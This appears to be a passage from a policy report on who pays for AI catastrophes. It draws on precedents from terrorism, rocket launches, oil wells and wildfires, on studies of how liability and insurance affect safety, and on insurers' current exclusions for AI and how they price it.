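After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the airlines whose planes had been hijacked faced claims far larger than their insurance. Within 11 days Congress limited their liability to the insurance they already had, offered the industry $15 billion in cash and loan guarantees, and created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund. Families who took money from the fund gave up the right to sue the airlines. About 97% of the families of the dead applied, and the fund paid them an average of about $2 million each. Including payments to the injured, the fund spent about $7 billion of public money.

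The original fund closed to new applicants at the end of 2003. Many rescue workers later became ill from the dust at the World Trade Center, and they could not claim until Congress reopened the fund in 2011.

Before the September 11 attacks, insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them about $60 billion in today's money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies or charged far more to cover it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout.

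Congress responded in November 2002 with a reinsurance programme meant to last three years. Insurers have to offer businesses terrorism cover, and the government pays part of the cost of a large attack. It pays only if the Treasury certifies the attack, which must have caused more than $5 million in insured losses, and if insured terrorism losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums from the relevant kinds of insurance. The Treasury pays 80% of losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20%. An insurer with $5 billion in premiums and $3 billion in losses would pay the first $1 billion and $400 million of the rest, and the Treasury would pay $1.6 billion. Payments by insurers and the government together stop at $100 billion a year, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness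 of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

The government charges nothing in advance for this reinsurance, but after an attack it recovers money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, which businesses across the country pay. If insured losses were $40 billion and the Treasury paid $10 billion of that, the 2025 formula would require it to collect 140% of its payment, or $14 billion. If losses were $90 billion and the Treasury paid $30 billion, the law would not require it to recover anything, because insurers would already have paid more than their $53.3 billion share under the formula. Taxpayers therefore bear more of the cost of the largest attacks.

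The Treasury has never certified an attack or paid anything, while insurers collected about $68 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2023. The cover is widely available and mostly affordable, but nobody knows whether it would stay that way without the government's promise. Congress has renewed the programme four times, and it now expires at the end of 2027. In June 2026 the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it again, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). The new expiry date would be December 2034, according to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026). Senators offered their own version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

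The programme would be of limited use after an AI-assisted biological attack. It reimburses insurers only for what their policies cover, and many policies exclude biological weapons. It also doesn't apply to life, health or home insurance. Cyberattacks can qualify, but only if the Treasury certifies them as terrorism, so the programme wouldn't cover the same damage if an AI agent caused it by accident.

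### Rocket launches

To encourage private companies to launch rockets, Congress decided in 1988 how the cost of an accident would be divided. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates the "maximum probable loss" for each launch, and the company must buy that much insurance for harm to outsiders. The company never has to buy more than $500 million of insurance, or whatever smaller amount it can reasonably buy (PolicyRisk, *§50914 Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, 2026).

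The FAA's maximum probable loss leaves out any accident with less than a one-in-ten-million chance of harming outsiders, so it can be lower than the worst possible loss. If a rocket had a one-in-a-million chance of doing $100 million of damage and a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting a full stadium, the company would insure against the $100 million accident but not the stadium accident.

The government may pay for damage above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today. PolicyRisk's *§50915 Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* (2026) notes that it pays only if Congress provides the money. The U.S. Code bars payment for wilful misconduct by the launch company, but allows it for claims the insurer rejected because of an exclusion usual in that kind of policy. The terrorism programme does not cover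 such claims.

No reported launch accident has been large enough to need federal money. In Satellite News' *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004), an industry lobbyist said commercial launches would "probably wither" without some sharing of the risk. Her group's members benefited from the arrangement. The industry had also operated with it for almost its whole life, so there was little evidence for or against her claim. Congress keeps renewing the arrangement. The defence bill of December 2024 extended it to September 2028, according to SpaceNews.

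This arrangement is attractive for AI because how much insurance the company must carry depends on the danger of each launch. But nobody can calculate the one-in-ten-million loss for a new AI model as engineers can for a rocket, which is the same problem as in the comparison with reactors.

### Wildfires

California courts make electricity companies pay for property that burns because of their equipment, even if they took reasonable care. The state set no limit on this liability. In November 2018 a power line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) started a fire that killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The company's equipment had also started several fires the year before. PG&E estimated that it might owe $30 billion, far more than its insurance would cover, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

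PG&E settled its wildfire claims for $25.5 billion. Insurers that had already paid their customers' claims received $11 billion in cash, local governments received $1 billion, and a trust for the victims received $13.5 billion, half of it in PG&E shares. Through the trust, people who had lost their homes became part-owners of the company responsible, and their compensation depended partly on its share price. By late 2024 the trust had paid about 70% of the value of the claims it had approved.

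In July 2019, while PG&E was still bankrupt, California created a wildfire fund of up to $21 billion for its three largest private electricity companies. Customers and shareholders each provide half. The fund reimburses a company for claims above roughly $1 billion a year if it holds an annual safety certificate. To get one, the company must have an approved fire-prevention plan and tie its executives' pay to safety. If regulators find that the company acted unreasonably, it must repay the fund, normally up to a cap based on the value of its network. The cap doesn't apply if the company showed wilful disregard for safety or had no valid certificate.

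This is close to the compliance defence that some people propose for AI developers, and it faced a difficult test in January 2025, when the Eaton fire started near Southern California Edison's equipment and destroyed about 9,400 buildings. Edison held a valid certificate at the time. The fund's administrator approved Edison's request for help that September (E&E News' *Southern California Edison to tap state wildfire fund for Eaton Fire costs* (2025)). Minutes from the California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund, show that the fund had not begun to pay Eaton claims in February 2026.

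Lawmakers feared that this one fire could use up the money. They closed the original fund to fires that started after 19 September 2025, as the California Catastrophe Response Council explains, and created an $18 billion account for later ones. They reached another deal in August 2026. LAist reported that Governor Gavin Newsom considered that deal only a partial reform and wanted to "ensure fire victims are never again turned into unsecured creditors".

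### The five cases compared

| Case | Rule before the event | Who paid | Who went short | Law afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil: Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Liability without fault; $75 million cap on damages, none on clean-up; $1 billion from a trust fund | BP, about $65 billion | Businesses that could not link their losses closely enough to the spill | Same system; cap now $167.8 million |
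| Vaccines: swine flu, 1976 | Ordinary tort law and private insurance, until Congress stepped in before vaccinations began | US government, roughly $90 million | People who could not prove that the vaccine had made them ill | No-fault fund for routine vaccines (1986); liability shield and a less generous fund for emergency ones (2005) |
| Terrorism: 11 September 2001 | Ordinary tort law; insurers covered terrorism at no extra charge | Insurers, about $60 billion in today's money; taxpayers, $7 billion through the first victims' fund | Rescue workers who fell ill later, until 2011 | Federal reinsurance: $200 million trigger, 20% deductible, 80% federal share, $100 billion cap, expires end of 2027 |
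| Rocket launches: no large accident yet | Before 1988, no federal promise to share the cost | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Insurance of up to $500 million; Congress may pay the next $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars; expires September 2028 |
| Wildfires: PG&E, 2017–2018 | Liability without fault and without a cap | PG&E and its insurers, $25.5 billion | Victims, who had received about 70% of their approved claims by late 2024 | Wildfire fund tied to safety certificates; new $18 billion account for fires since September 2025 |

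### Whether insurers always leave and governments always pay

The terrorism case fits the common account that insurers leave after the first shock and the government takes their place. The other cases fit it less well. In 1976, insurers left before the vaccine had hurt anyone. After Deepwater Horizon, the reinsurer Munich Re advertised $10 billion to $20 billion of cover for offshore drilling, although the Congressional Research Service does not report whether anyone bought it.

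Cyber insurers also stayed in the market after a bad year. The NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion in 2017, yet claims used up only 32% of American cyber premiums that year, and prices stayed stable. Trout thinks insurers handle dangers they know about well, even when they are unsure of the odds, but handle dangers they never considered badly. His example is COVID-19. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well, while property insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily on business interruption policies. Some property insurers believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled that they did not.

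Knowing how much insurers lost makes it easier to decide which dangers they overlooked. Trout also acknowledges that cyber insurance is profitable partly because policies exclude or limit cover for the worst attacks. Insurers who foresee an AI catastrophe may therefore exclude it rather than set a price for covering it.

Congress took about two weeks to pass the swine flu law and 11 days to pass the airline law, and in both cases taxpayers took on most of the new cost. The terrorism programme took 14 months and the Oil Pollution Act took 17, and those laws recover much of the money from industry or its customers. With so few cases, this may be a coincidence. But a government that has to keep planes flying or start vaccinating within weeks is in a weak position to bargain with the companies it needs. The same could be true after an AI disaster if hospitals and banks relied on the model that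 had failed.

These cases are also well known because something went badly wrong, or because Congress feared it would. Most accidents attract far less attention. A 2007 GAO study found 51 oil spills from ships since 1990 that had cost more than $1 million. Only 10 of them exceeded the shipowner's cap and so led to claims on the trust fund. Famous disasters probably make governments look more generous than they usually are. Congress created no comparable fund for the families of the 168 people killed in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

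All five cases are small compared with the worst AI scenarios. The payments in the table total about $160 billion, though not all are adjusted for inflation. The $2 trillion of harm in the earlier example of an AI model is more than 12 times that.

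## Measured effects of liability and insurance rules on accidents

A disaster shows who paid under the rules of the time, but not whether different rules would have prevented it, so economists compare places where the rules changed with similar places where they did not. Suppose one state makes its factories carry insurance, and accidents there fall from 100 a year to 70, while accidents in a neighbouring state without the rule fall from 100 to 90. Accidents in the first state would probably have fallen by 10 anyway, so economists attribute the remaining fall of 20 to the rule. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if accidents in both states would have fallen by the same amount without the rule, which nobody can check directly.

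Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI developers. The measurements come from oil wells, factories, petrol stations, roads and hospitals.

### Companies that could not pay

When an oil company goes bankrupt without plugging its wells, the state has to deal with these orphan wells, which can pollute groundwater. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond, under which an insurer promises to pay for the clean-up if the company does not. Insurers charged more to companies with bad safety records and to those that could not cover their own environmental costs, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

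In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the law to test whether companies take more risks when bankruptcy protects them. Each company had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. About 15% of companies left the industry that year, up from 9% the year before. Among the smallest fifth of companies, 28% left. Companies that left after the law took effect abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease than those that had left earlier. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs.

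The largest companies' violations hardly changed, as Shavell's model predicts for companies that could already pay for the damage they might cause. The improvement among small companies came partly from better practices and partly from the worst operators leaving and larger, more careful companies taking over their production.

The evidence is weakest for blowouts, the accidents most like a catastrophe. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so he used statewide totals. When he added Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to nearly 100%.

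*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studied a change in the opposite direction. Under the US Superfund law, whoever owns or operates a toxic site has to pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million for sites on the government's priority list. If a subsidiary cannot pay, the government may pursue its parent company. Until 1998, courts in seven of the eleven federal circuits in the study could hold a parent liable for controlling its subsidiary or, in some circuits, for merely having the power to control it. Courts in the other four required something like fraud. The Supreme Court then rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which reduced parents' exposure to liability in the seven circuits.

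Over the next five years, plants in those circuits put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. Akey and Appel compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals, so a general decline in one company or industry is unlikely to explain the difference. The affected plants also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, while their output and employment stayed about the same. The effects were concentrated in subsidiaries close to insolvency, as the judgment-proof model predicts.

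Plant operators report their own emissions, though the government audits some of them and can fine those who lie. A larger limitation is that the figures include waste in landfills, much of it legal, so they measure how careful the operators were rather than how many people they hurt.

This case is relevant to AI developers, such as Google DeepMind, that belong to larger companies. A parent could put its most dangerous projects in a subsidiary with few assets, and victims would then have to persuade a court to make the parent pay.

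A company can also give dangerous work to another company. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that cause disease many years after exposure. A large company that gives such work to a small one can protect its own assets from victims' claims, and the small company may no longer exist when the victims sue. In a later book chapter, Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky industries. But they counted companies rather than accidents, and small companies enter an industry for many reasons.

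*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compares state laws on hazardous waste, casts some doubt on this account. It found that strict liability made pollution releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. The reduction appeared only when the statistical model allowed for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted strict liability, so the result depends on whether the model represented that influence correctly.

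### Petrol tanks and car insurance

Making companies insure reduces accidents only if the insurer acts to reduce the risk. Underground fuel tanks are a good test of this. In the late 1980s, the US federal government began requiring petrol stations to show that they had at least $1 million to cover each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created state funds to provide this cover. They financed the funds mainly through fuel taxes and charged stations a small flat fee, typically about $100 per tank per year, regardless of the tank's age or condition.

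Michigan's fund for cleaning up fuel leaks at gas stations ran out of money, and from July 1995 stations there had to buy private insurance. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund going, and Indiana left its fund unchanged. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that leaks in Michigan then fell by more than 20% relative to the other two states. The paper estimates that Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up.

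Private insurance premiums gave owners a reason to replace risky tanks. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 a year for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Choosing a double-walled tank added about $2,600 to $3,000 to the purchase price but saved the owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value at the time of purchase.

Private insurance also gave owners a reason to hide leaks, because the same insurer raised premiums by 10–20% after a leak. If Michigan's owners reported a smaller share of their leaks after the switch, the true improvement was smaller than the measured one. Yin and colleagues doubt that owners hid many leaks. Owners who concealed a leak risked fines of $11,000 a day, state inspectors visited 30–40% of Michigan's sites each year, and owners had to get a site tested when they closed or replaced a tank.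 But there are no good data on unreported leaks, and only one state made the switch.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, also found that insurance reduced leaks. They argue that fines work badly because small stations can go bankrupt instead of paying, and that safety rules work badly because regulators can't inspect every station. Checking that a station has insurance is much easier. This advantage would matter less for frontier AI because there are only a handful of developers to inspect.

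Car insurance, by contrast, seems to have increased traffic deaths. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, compared US states from 1970 to 1998, when many made insurance compulsory or adopted no-fault rules. Under a no-fault rule, an injured person's own insurer pays regardless of who caused the crash, and the law limits lawsuits between drivers. The study found that wider insurance cover led to more deaths and that no-fault rules increased deaths by about 6%. NBER's summary of the paper, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, puts the increase from no-fault rules at about 10%. A later comparison of states from 1982 to 2006, *On the Road Again*, found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum amount of cover.

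These results are less secure than the ones for fuel tanks. States may have changed their insurance laws for reasons related to how dangerous their roads were. Cohen and Dehejia addressed this with instrumental variables, a technique that needs an outside factor that affects insurance but has no other influence on deaths. Nobody can fully verify that a factor meets this condition. RAND's David Loughran found in 2001 that no-fault rules had no clear effect on accidents.

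The difference between tanks and cars fits Shavell's theory. An insurer could find out how old a tank was and what it was made of, but in those years it could not see whether a customer was speeding, so he paid much the same premium however he drove on a given day. Insurance might have made drivers less careful even though they were also risking their own lives. The managers of an AI company would probably be in much less danger from their product than a driver is from his car.

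Insurers currently don't know which safety practices prevent AI disasters, so insuring AI developers is more like insuring drivers than petrol stations. A government fund that charged developers by computing power alone would repeat the state tank funds' mistake of not charging less for safer practices.

Trout is more optimistic about insurance against catastrophes than against ordinary product failures. Customers already punish a company whose product fails them, so insurers have less to correct. He thinks insurers would do the most good if the law led developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, and barred them from using "pure captives" (insurers owned by the single company they cover). His argument draws on economic theory and case studies, and the measurements above don't test it because they don't cover catastrophes.

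### Limits on damages in medicine

Economists have measured the effect of damages on safety most often in medical malpractice. Many US states cap what patients can receive for pain and suffering. The economist Zenon Zabinski and the law professor Bernard Black studied five states that introduced such caps between 2003 and 2005. They used hospital records to count preventable complications, such as infections and surgical instruments left inside patients. Rates of these complications gradually rose after the caps, relative to rates in other states. However, five states are a small sample, and hospitals may have changed how they recorded complications.

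Other researchers have found little or no harm from weaker liability. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena found no decline in the quality of hospital care after states capped damages, though quality did seem to improve where the law began to hold doctors to a higher standard of care. Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in US military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers cannot sue for malpractice but their family members can. The hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who couldn't sue, and those patients did no worse on the outcomes measured.

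The effects are weak partly because doctors rarely pay damages themselves. Their insurers pay, and a doctor's premium often depends more on specialty and location than on his record. A frontier developer can buy very little insurance against a catastrophe, so a cap on damages would change what it expects to pay much more directly. Frakes and Jena's result about standards is also encouraging for negligence law, since it suggests that the standard of care courts require can matter even when the size of the award does not.

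### Medical implants and suppliers of general-purpose materials

Liability can also stop companies from selling useful products. In the 1980s a small Texas company called Vitek made jaw implants that each contained a few cents' worth of Teflon bought from the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won almost all of the cases but spent far more on lawyers than it had earned from selling Teflon for implants. In the early 1990s it and other large suppliers stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

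The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo used this episode to measure the effect of liability on innovation. After 1990, patents for implants fell by about a third compared with patents for other medical devices. The suppliers' own patents for new polymers did not fall significantly. The loss of innovation was therefore among the companies that needed the materials, and most of those companies had not made the faulty implants. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from most such lawsuits. Patents are an imperfect measure, since some of the missing inventions might have been useless or dangerous.

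Like Teflon, a frontier model has one supplier that sells it for thousands of uses and earns little from most of them. Suppose that each year hospitals pay a developer $10 million to use its model, and the developer expects lawsuits over their patients to cost it $30 million. The developer could refuse to serve hospitals, even if the model saved many lives there. Start-ups building medical products on the model would have to find another supplier or close. The developer would lose very little revenue and keep improving its models for other customers.

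The comparison is weaker for catastrophes. DuPont could avoid the risk by leaving one small market, but a developer that stopped selling to hospitals would still have a model that could help someone make a pathogen. A developer can also change its model and monitor how customers use it, whereas DuPont had little control over Teflon once Vitek bought it. The implant evidence is therefore mainly a reason to be careful about making developers pay for deployers' mistakes. It is less relevant to liability for misuse that the developer is best placed to prevent.

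Liability can also encourage innovation. In an earlier paper, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patents fell after states limited malpractice claims against doctors and hospitals. Doctors who were less afraid of lawsuits probably had less reason to buy safer equipment. This gives some support to Weil's expectation that liability would lead AI companies to look for better safeguards.

### How much applies to frontier developers

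The studies of Texas drillers and toxic waste are good evidence that companies take less care when they can leave others to pay for the harm they cause, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for OpenAI or Google. Four-fifths of the Texas companies had less than about $1 million in annual revenue. In Shavell's model, a company's care depends on its assets relative to the harm it could do, so a developer with $200 billion that might cause $2 trillion of harm is in the same position as a driller with $20,000 that might cause $200,000. But a large developer also has much more reputation, future profit and regulatory goodwill to lose than a tiny driller does.

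Texas could also rely on a working market in bonds. Insurers knew roughly what it cost to plug a well and could look up a company's record. If a legislature required AI developers to obtain a $1 trillion bond, no insurer would sell one, so the rule would work as a ban.

Catastrophes would be too rare for researchers to measure a rule's effect on them directly. If five developers each had a 1% chance of causing one in any year, the world could expect one about every 20 years. A rule that halved the risk would reduce that to one every 40 years, and it would take centuries to tell the two rates apart. Researchers would have to measure something more frequent, such as break-ins by AI agents or spending on safeguards, and hope that changes in it reflected changes in the risk of catastrophe. That may have been true in the oil fields, where rule violations and blowouts both fell. It is uncertain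 whether it would be true for AI, and Weil's proposal to charge developers for near misses faces the same uncertainty.

Even for everyday failures, a fair comparison will be hard to find. Researchers could compare a driller operating in Texas with one operating in Louisiana, but an AI developer usually releases the same model across the whole country. If California made developers strictly liable and they improved their safeguards in response, people in Nevada would get the safer model too, and a comparison of the two states would show no effect.

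## What insurers will and will not cover

Michigan's petrol stations leaked less after 1995 because private insurers were willing to cover them and could tell a risky tank from a safe one. Insurers are not yet willing to cover catastrophes caused by AI, and they cannot yet tell a risky AI system from a safe one. In 2026 a few insurers sold small policies for AI errors, while many more got permission to exclude AI-related claims from the policies businesses already had.

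### Exclusions from ordinary policies

Most American companies have a general liability policy, which pays if the company injures someone, damages property or defames a competitor. Insurers mostly use standard wording from the data company Verisk, which introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes the two main forms. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury and for "advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for advertising and personal injury claims, so a policy with this exclusion might still cover a company whose AI system killed someone.

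More than 60 groups of insurers applied to state regulators in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026). Gregory Allen wrote it for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Fathom paid for the work, and he recommends a scheme that Fathom developed. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover just because the plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint.

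Insurers with approval can exclude AI but don't have to, so these numbers overstate how many policies exclude it. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions, and a spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the company adopts Verisk's forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Verisk is nevertheless considering further exclusions for AI agents.

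In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, published a table showing whether eight common types of corporate insurance cover 14 kinds of AI loss. Allen reports that it lists coverage as excluded for 90 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and available for 13. The 13 include injury and property damage from defective AI, which would be among the largest losses in a catastrophe. But the table came out before Verisk's new forms, one of which, CG 40 47, lets insurers exclude injuries too.

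Many policies don't mention AI at all. Insurers call this silent cover, and the broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90% of the AI risk they have taken on. A customer may not learn whether a silent policy pays until a court decides. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction. The drug company Merck and its insurers argued for years over whether the policies' war exclusions applied to $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear the case. Victims of an AI-assisted attack by a foreign government could face a similar delay.

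### Specialist policies and developers' own cover

Policies written specifically for AI have low limits and mostly cover everyday failures. Munich Re agrees on an acceptable error rate with the customer and pays if the model exceeds it. Munich Re and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, each cover up to $50 million. Armilla, another specialist, covers up to $25 million. A Munich Re subsidiary sells cover to small businesses for accidents such as water damage caused by a chatbot's faulty installation instructions. A policy that pays when a model makes too many errors would pay nothing to the victims of an attack if the model had given the attacker accurate help.

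The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Aon, which arranged the cover, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that build frontier models. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own money.

Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers they would own. If a developer puts $1 billion into one, victims may be able to reach the money more easily if the developer goes bankrupt, but it still belongs to the same shareholders. Unless the captive buys reinsurance, no outsider shares the loss or has a reason to inspect the developer.

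Anthropic warns in its 2026 share prospectus that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning does not show how likely Anthropic thinks such an incident is. But it matches what brokers and insurers say about the market.

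Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to figures in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is almost 440 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. Anthropic has also agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If it went bankrupt, the cloud companies would probably claim alongside the victims, who might not get all of Anthropic's cash and investments.

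In the earlier example of a pathogen that kills 3,000 people, the families win $15 billion. A $300 million policy would pay 2% of that, and a $50 million policy about 0.3%. Even California's $1 billion property damage threshold for a catastrophe is more than three times OpenAI's reported insurance limit.

### Why the largest losses are hard to insure

The Geneva Association judged generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable and found that it failed three outright. One problem is the size of the largest possible loss. Another is that customers know far more than insurers about how they use AI, so those with the riskiest systems are the keenest to buy cover. An insurer that cannot identify them has to charge everyone more or leave the market.

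Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes, and the AI losses they have seen vary widely. Air Canada lost C$812 because its chatbot invented a discount, while Anthropic's copyright settlement was more than a million times larger. An insurer could learn almost nothing about the cost of an epidemic caused by AI from averaging such cases.

Insurers also face the risk that one model fails at thousands of companies at once. The insurer in the first example had 10,000 customers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a $10 million claim. If their accidents are independent, claims will exceed $200 million in only about one year in 600. Now suppose all the customers use the same model, and the only danger is a fault that hits all of them at once, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance per year. Claims still average $100 million a year, so the premium needed to cover them is still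 $10,000 per customer. But in the year the fault appears, the insurer owes $100 billion.

This example is extreme, but three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Its 37 authors include employees of AIUC, Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, and its lead author is AIUC's Cristian Trout. They think policies covering AI agents could reach limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. But for now they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the model provider.

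Past losses from crime are a poor guide to future ones, because criminals study safeguards and share ways around them. A year without an attack may only mean that nobody tried hard enough. AI can also make attacks cheaper. Allen quotes an analyst at CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, as saying that the cost of paying a team used to limit how many ransomware attacks were worth attempting. If AI agents can do the team's work, criminals can afford to attack companies that were once too small to be worth it.

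A customer's AI system can also change substantially during a typical one-year policy, so an insurer's initial test may not reflect the system it is covering by the end. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, which means an eightfold increase over a year. Insurers may also be unable to test the most capable models. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, so most insurers could not assess it.

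The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about whether AI can be insured would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will probably develop. Their argument is plausible for defamation and faulty advice, but those claims do little to help insurers price a disaster that could exceed all their capital.

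### Building a price from expert forecasts

An insurer with no data on past losses could ask experts how likely a catastrophe is. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if there were also stronger safeguards on models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

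If we value each death at $10 million, such an epidemic would do at least $1 trillion of harm. Without the safeguards, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk, or $12 billion a year in expected harm. With them, it adds 0.1 points, or $1 billion a year.

An insurer might cover all developers under one policy for up to $10 billion. If the developers were certain to be liable for an epidemic that AI had made possible, the insurer would expect to pay $120 million a year without the safeguards and $10 million with them. But liability is far from certain. If victims had a one-in-four chance of winning, those figures would fall to $30 million and $2.5 million. Two reasonable insurers using the same median forecasts could therefore arrive at figures of $2.5 million and $120 million, a 48-fold difference. Disagreements among individual experts would widen the range further.

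The insurer also needs $10 billion available in case the epidemic happens. If its investors want an extra 6% a year for putting that money at risk, the premium must include another $600 million. They would want less if the same capital could also back policies against storms and fires. At 6%, if the developer were certain to be held liable, the premium would total $720 million without the safeguards and $610 million with them. The safeguards would cut expected claims by 92% but the premium by only 15%. So even if the insurer forecast the risk accurately, developers might get only a fairly small percentage off their premiums.

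Most of the experts thought AI was still years away from matching the virologists, but tests run before the study came out suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. The experts' estimates of the risk could still be right, but an insurer would have no comparable way to check them.

Trout and colleagues suggest basing premiums partly on how a customer's system performs in tests. This could work well for common errors, because a few thousand trials are enough to measure a failure rate of 1%. It would work much less well for the rare failures that cause catastrophes, for the same reasons that limit developers' own safety tests.

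### When insurance makes developers more careful

Insurance reduces a developer's loss from an accident, which weakens its incentive to be careful. Insurance can therefore make the developer more careful only if the insurer does enough to offset this. Trout (2025) sets out two steps for predicting when that will happen.

The analysis starts with how careful a company would be without insurance. A company that already takes the right amount of care has nothing to gain from an insurer's supervision. Frontier developers may take too little care because they could not pay for the worst accidents, they are racing one another, and their founders may be overconfident. Trout thinks the shortfall in care is largest for catastrophes, so he expects insurance to help most there.

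An insurer can inspect a developer and charge less for safer practices. It can also refuse to cover a dangerous release, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an insurer might want to do these things because lower risks allow lower premiums, which attract customers, and because any accident prevented after the sale saves it money. But insurers don't always act on these incentives. Trout acknowledges that critics have found insurers that underpriced risks to win business, failed to cooperate or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

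David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse to cover a company's executives if its staff had reported a safety problem internally, the Hindustan Times reports. This would give executives a personal reason to fix problems, but also a reason to discourage employees from reporting them.

Governments could require developers to buy insurance. Trout compares two kinds of mandate and prefers the narrower one. A broad, shallow mandate would cover many kinds of harm up to a low limit and let developers choose almost any insurer. A narrow, deep mandate would cover only catastrophes, with much higher limits, and would steer developers towards a single specialised insurer.

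A higher policy limit gives an insurer reason to spend more on supervision. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. An insurer with a $300 million policy expects to pay $3 million a year, so it would never spend more than that on prevention. With a $50 billion policy, it expects to pay $500 million a year, which would justify hiring many engineers. A single insurer also has more reason to fund research, because it has no rivals who could copy the results.

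The same features make mistakes more harmful. A $50 billion policy removes far more of the developer's own risk than a $300 million one, so an insurer that offers a high limit but inspects poorly could do more damage than no insurer at all. A single insurer would also face no competition, so a developer it treated unfairly could not go elsewhere. The narrow mandate is still the better design for catastrophes, because a policy that runs out after $300 million would leave most of the loss uncovered. But nobody currently sells $50 billion of cover, and Trout accepts that an insurer of this kind is unlikely to appear unless the law creates the demand. Trout works for AIUC, so he would gain professionally from a larger market for AI insurance.

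### What happened with cyber insurance

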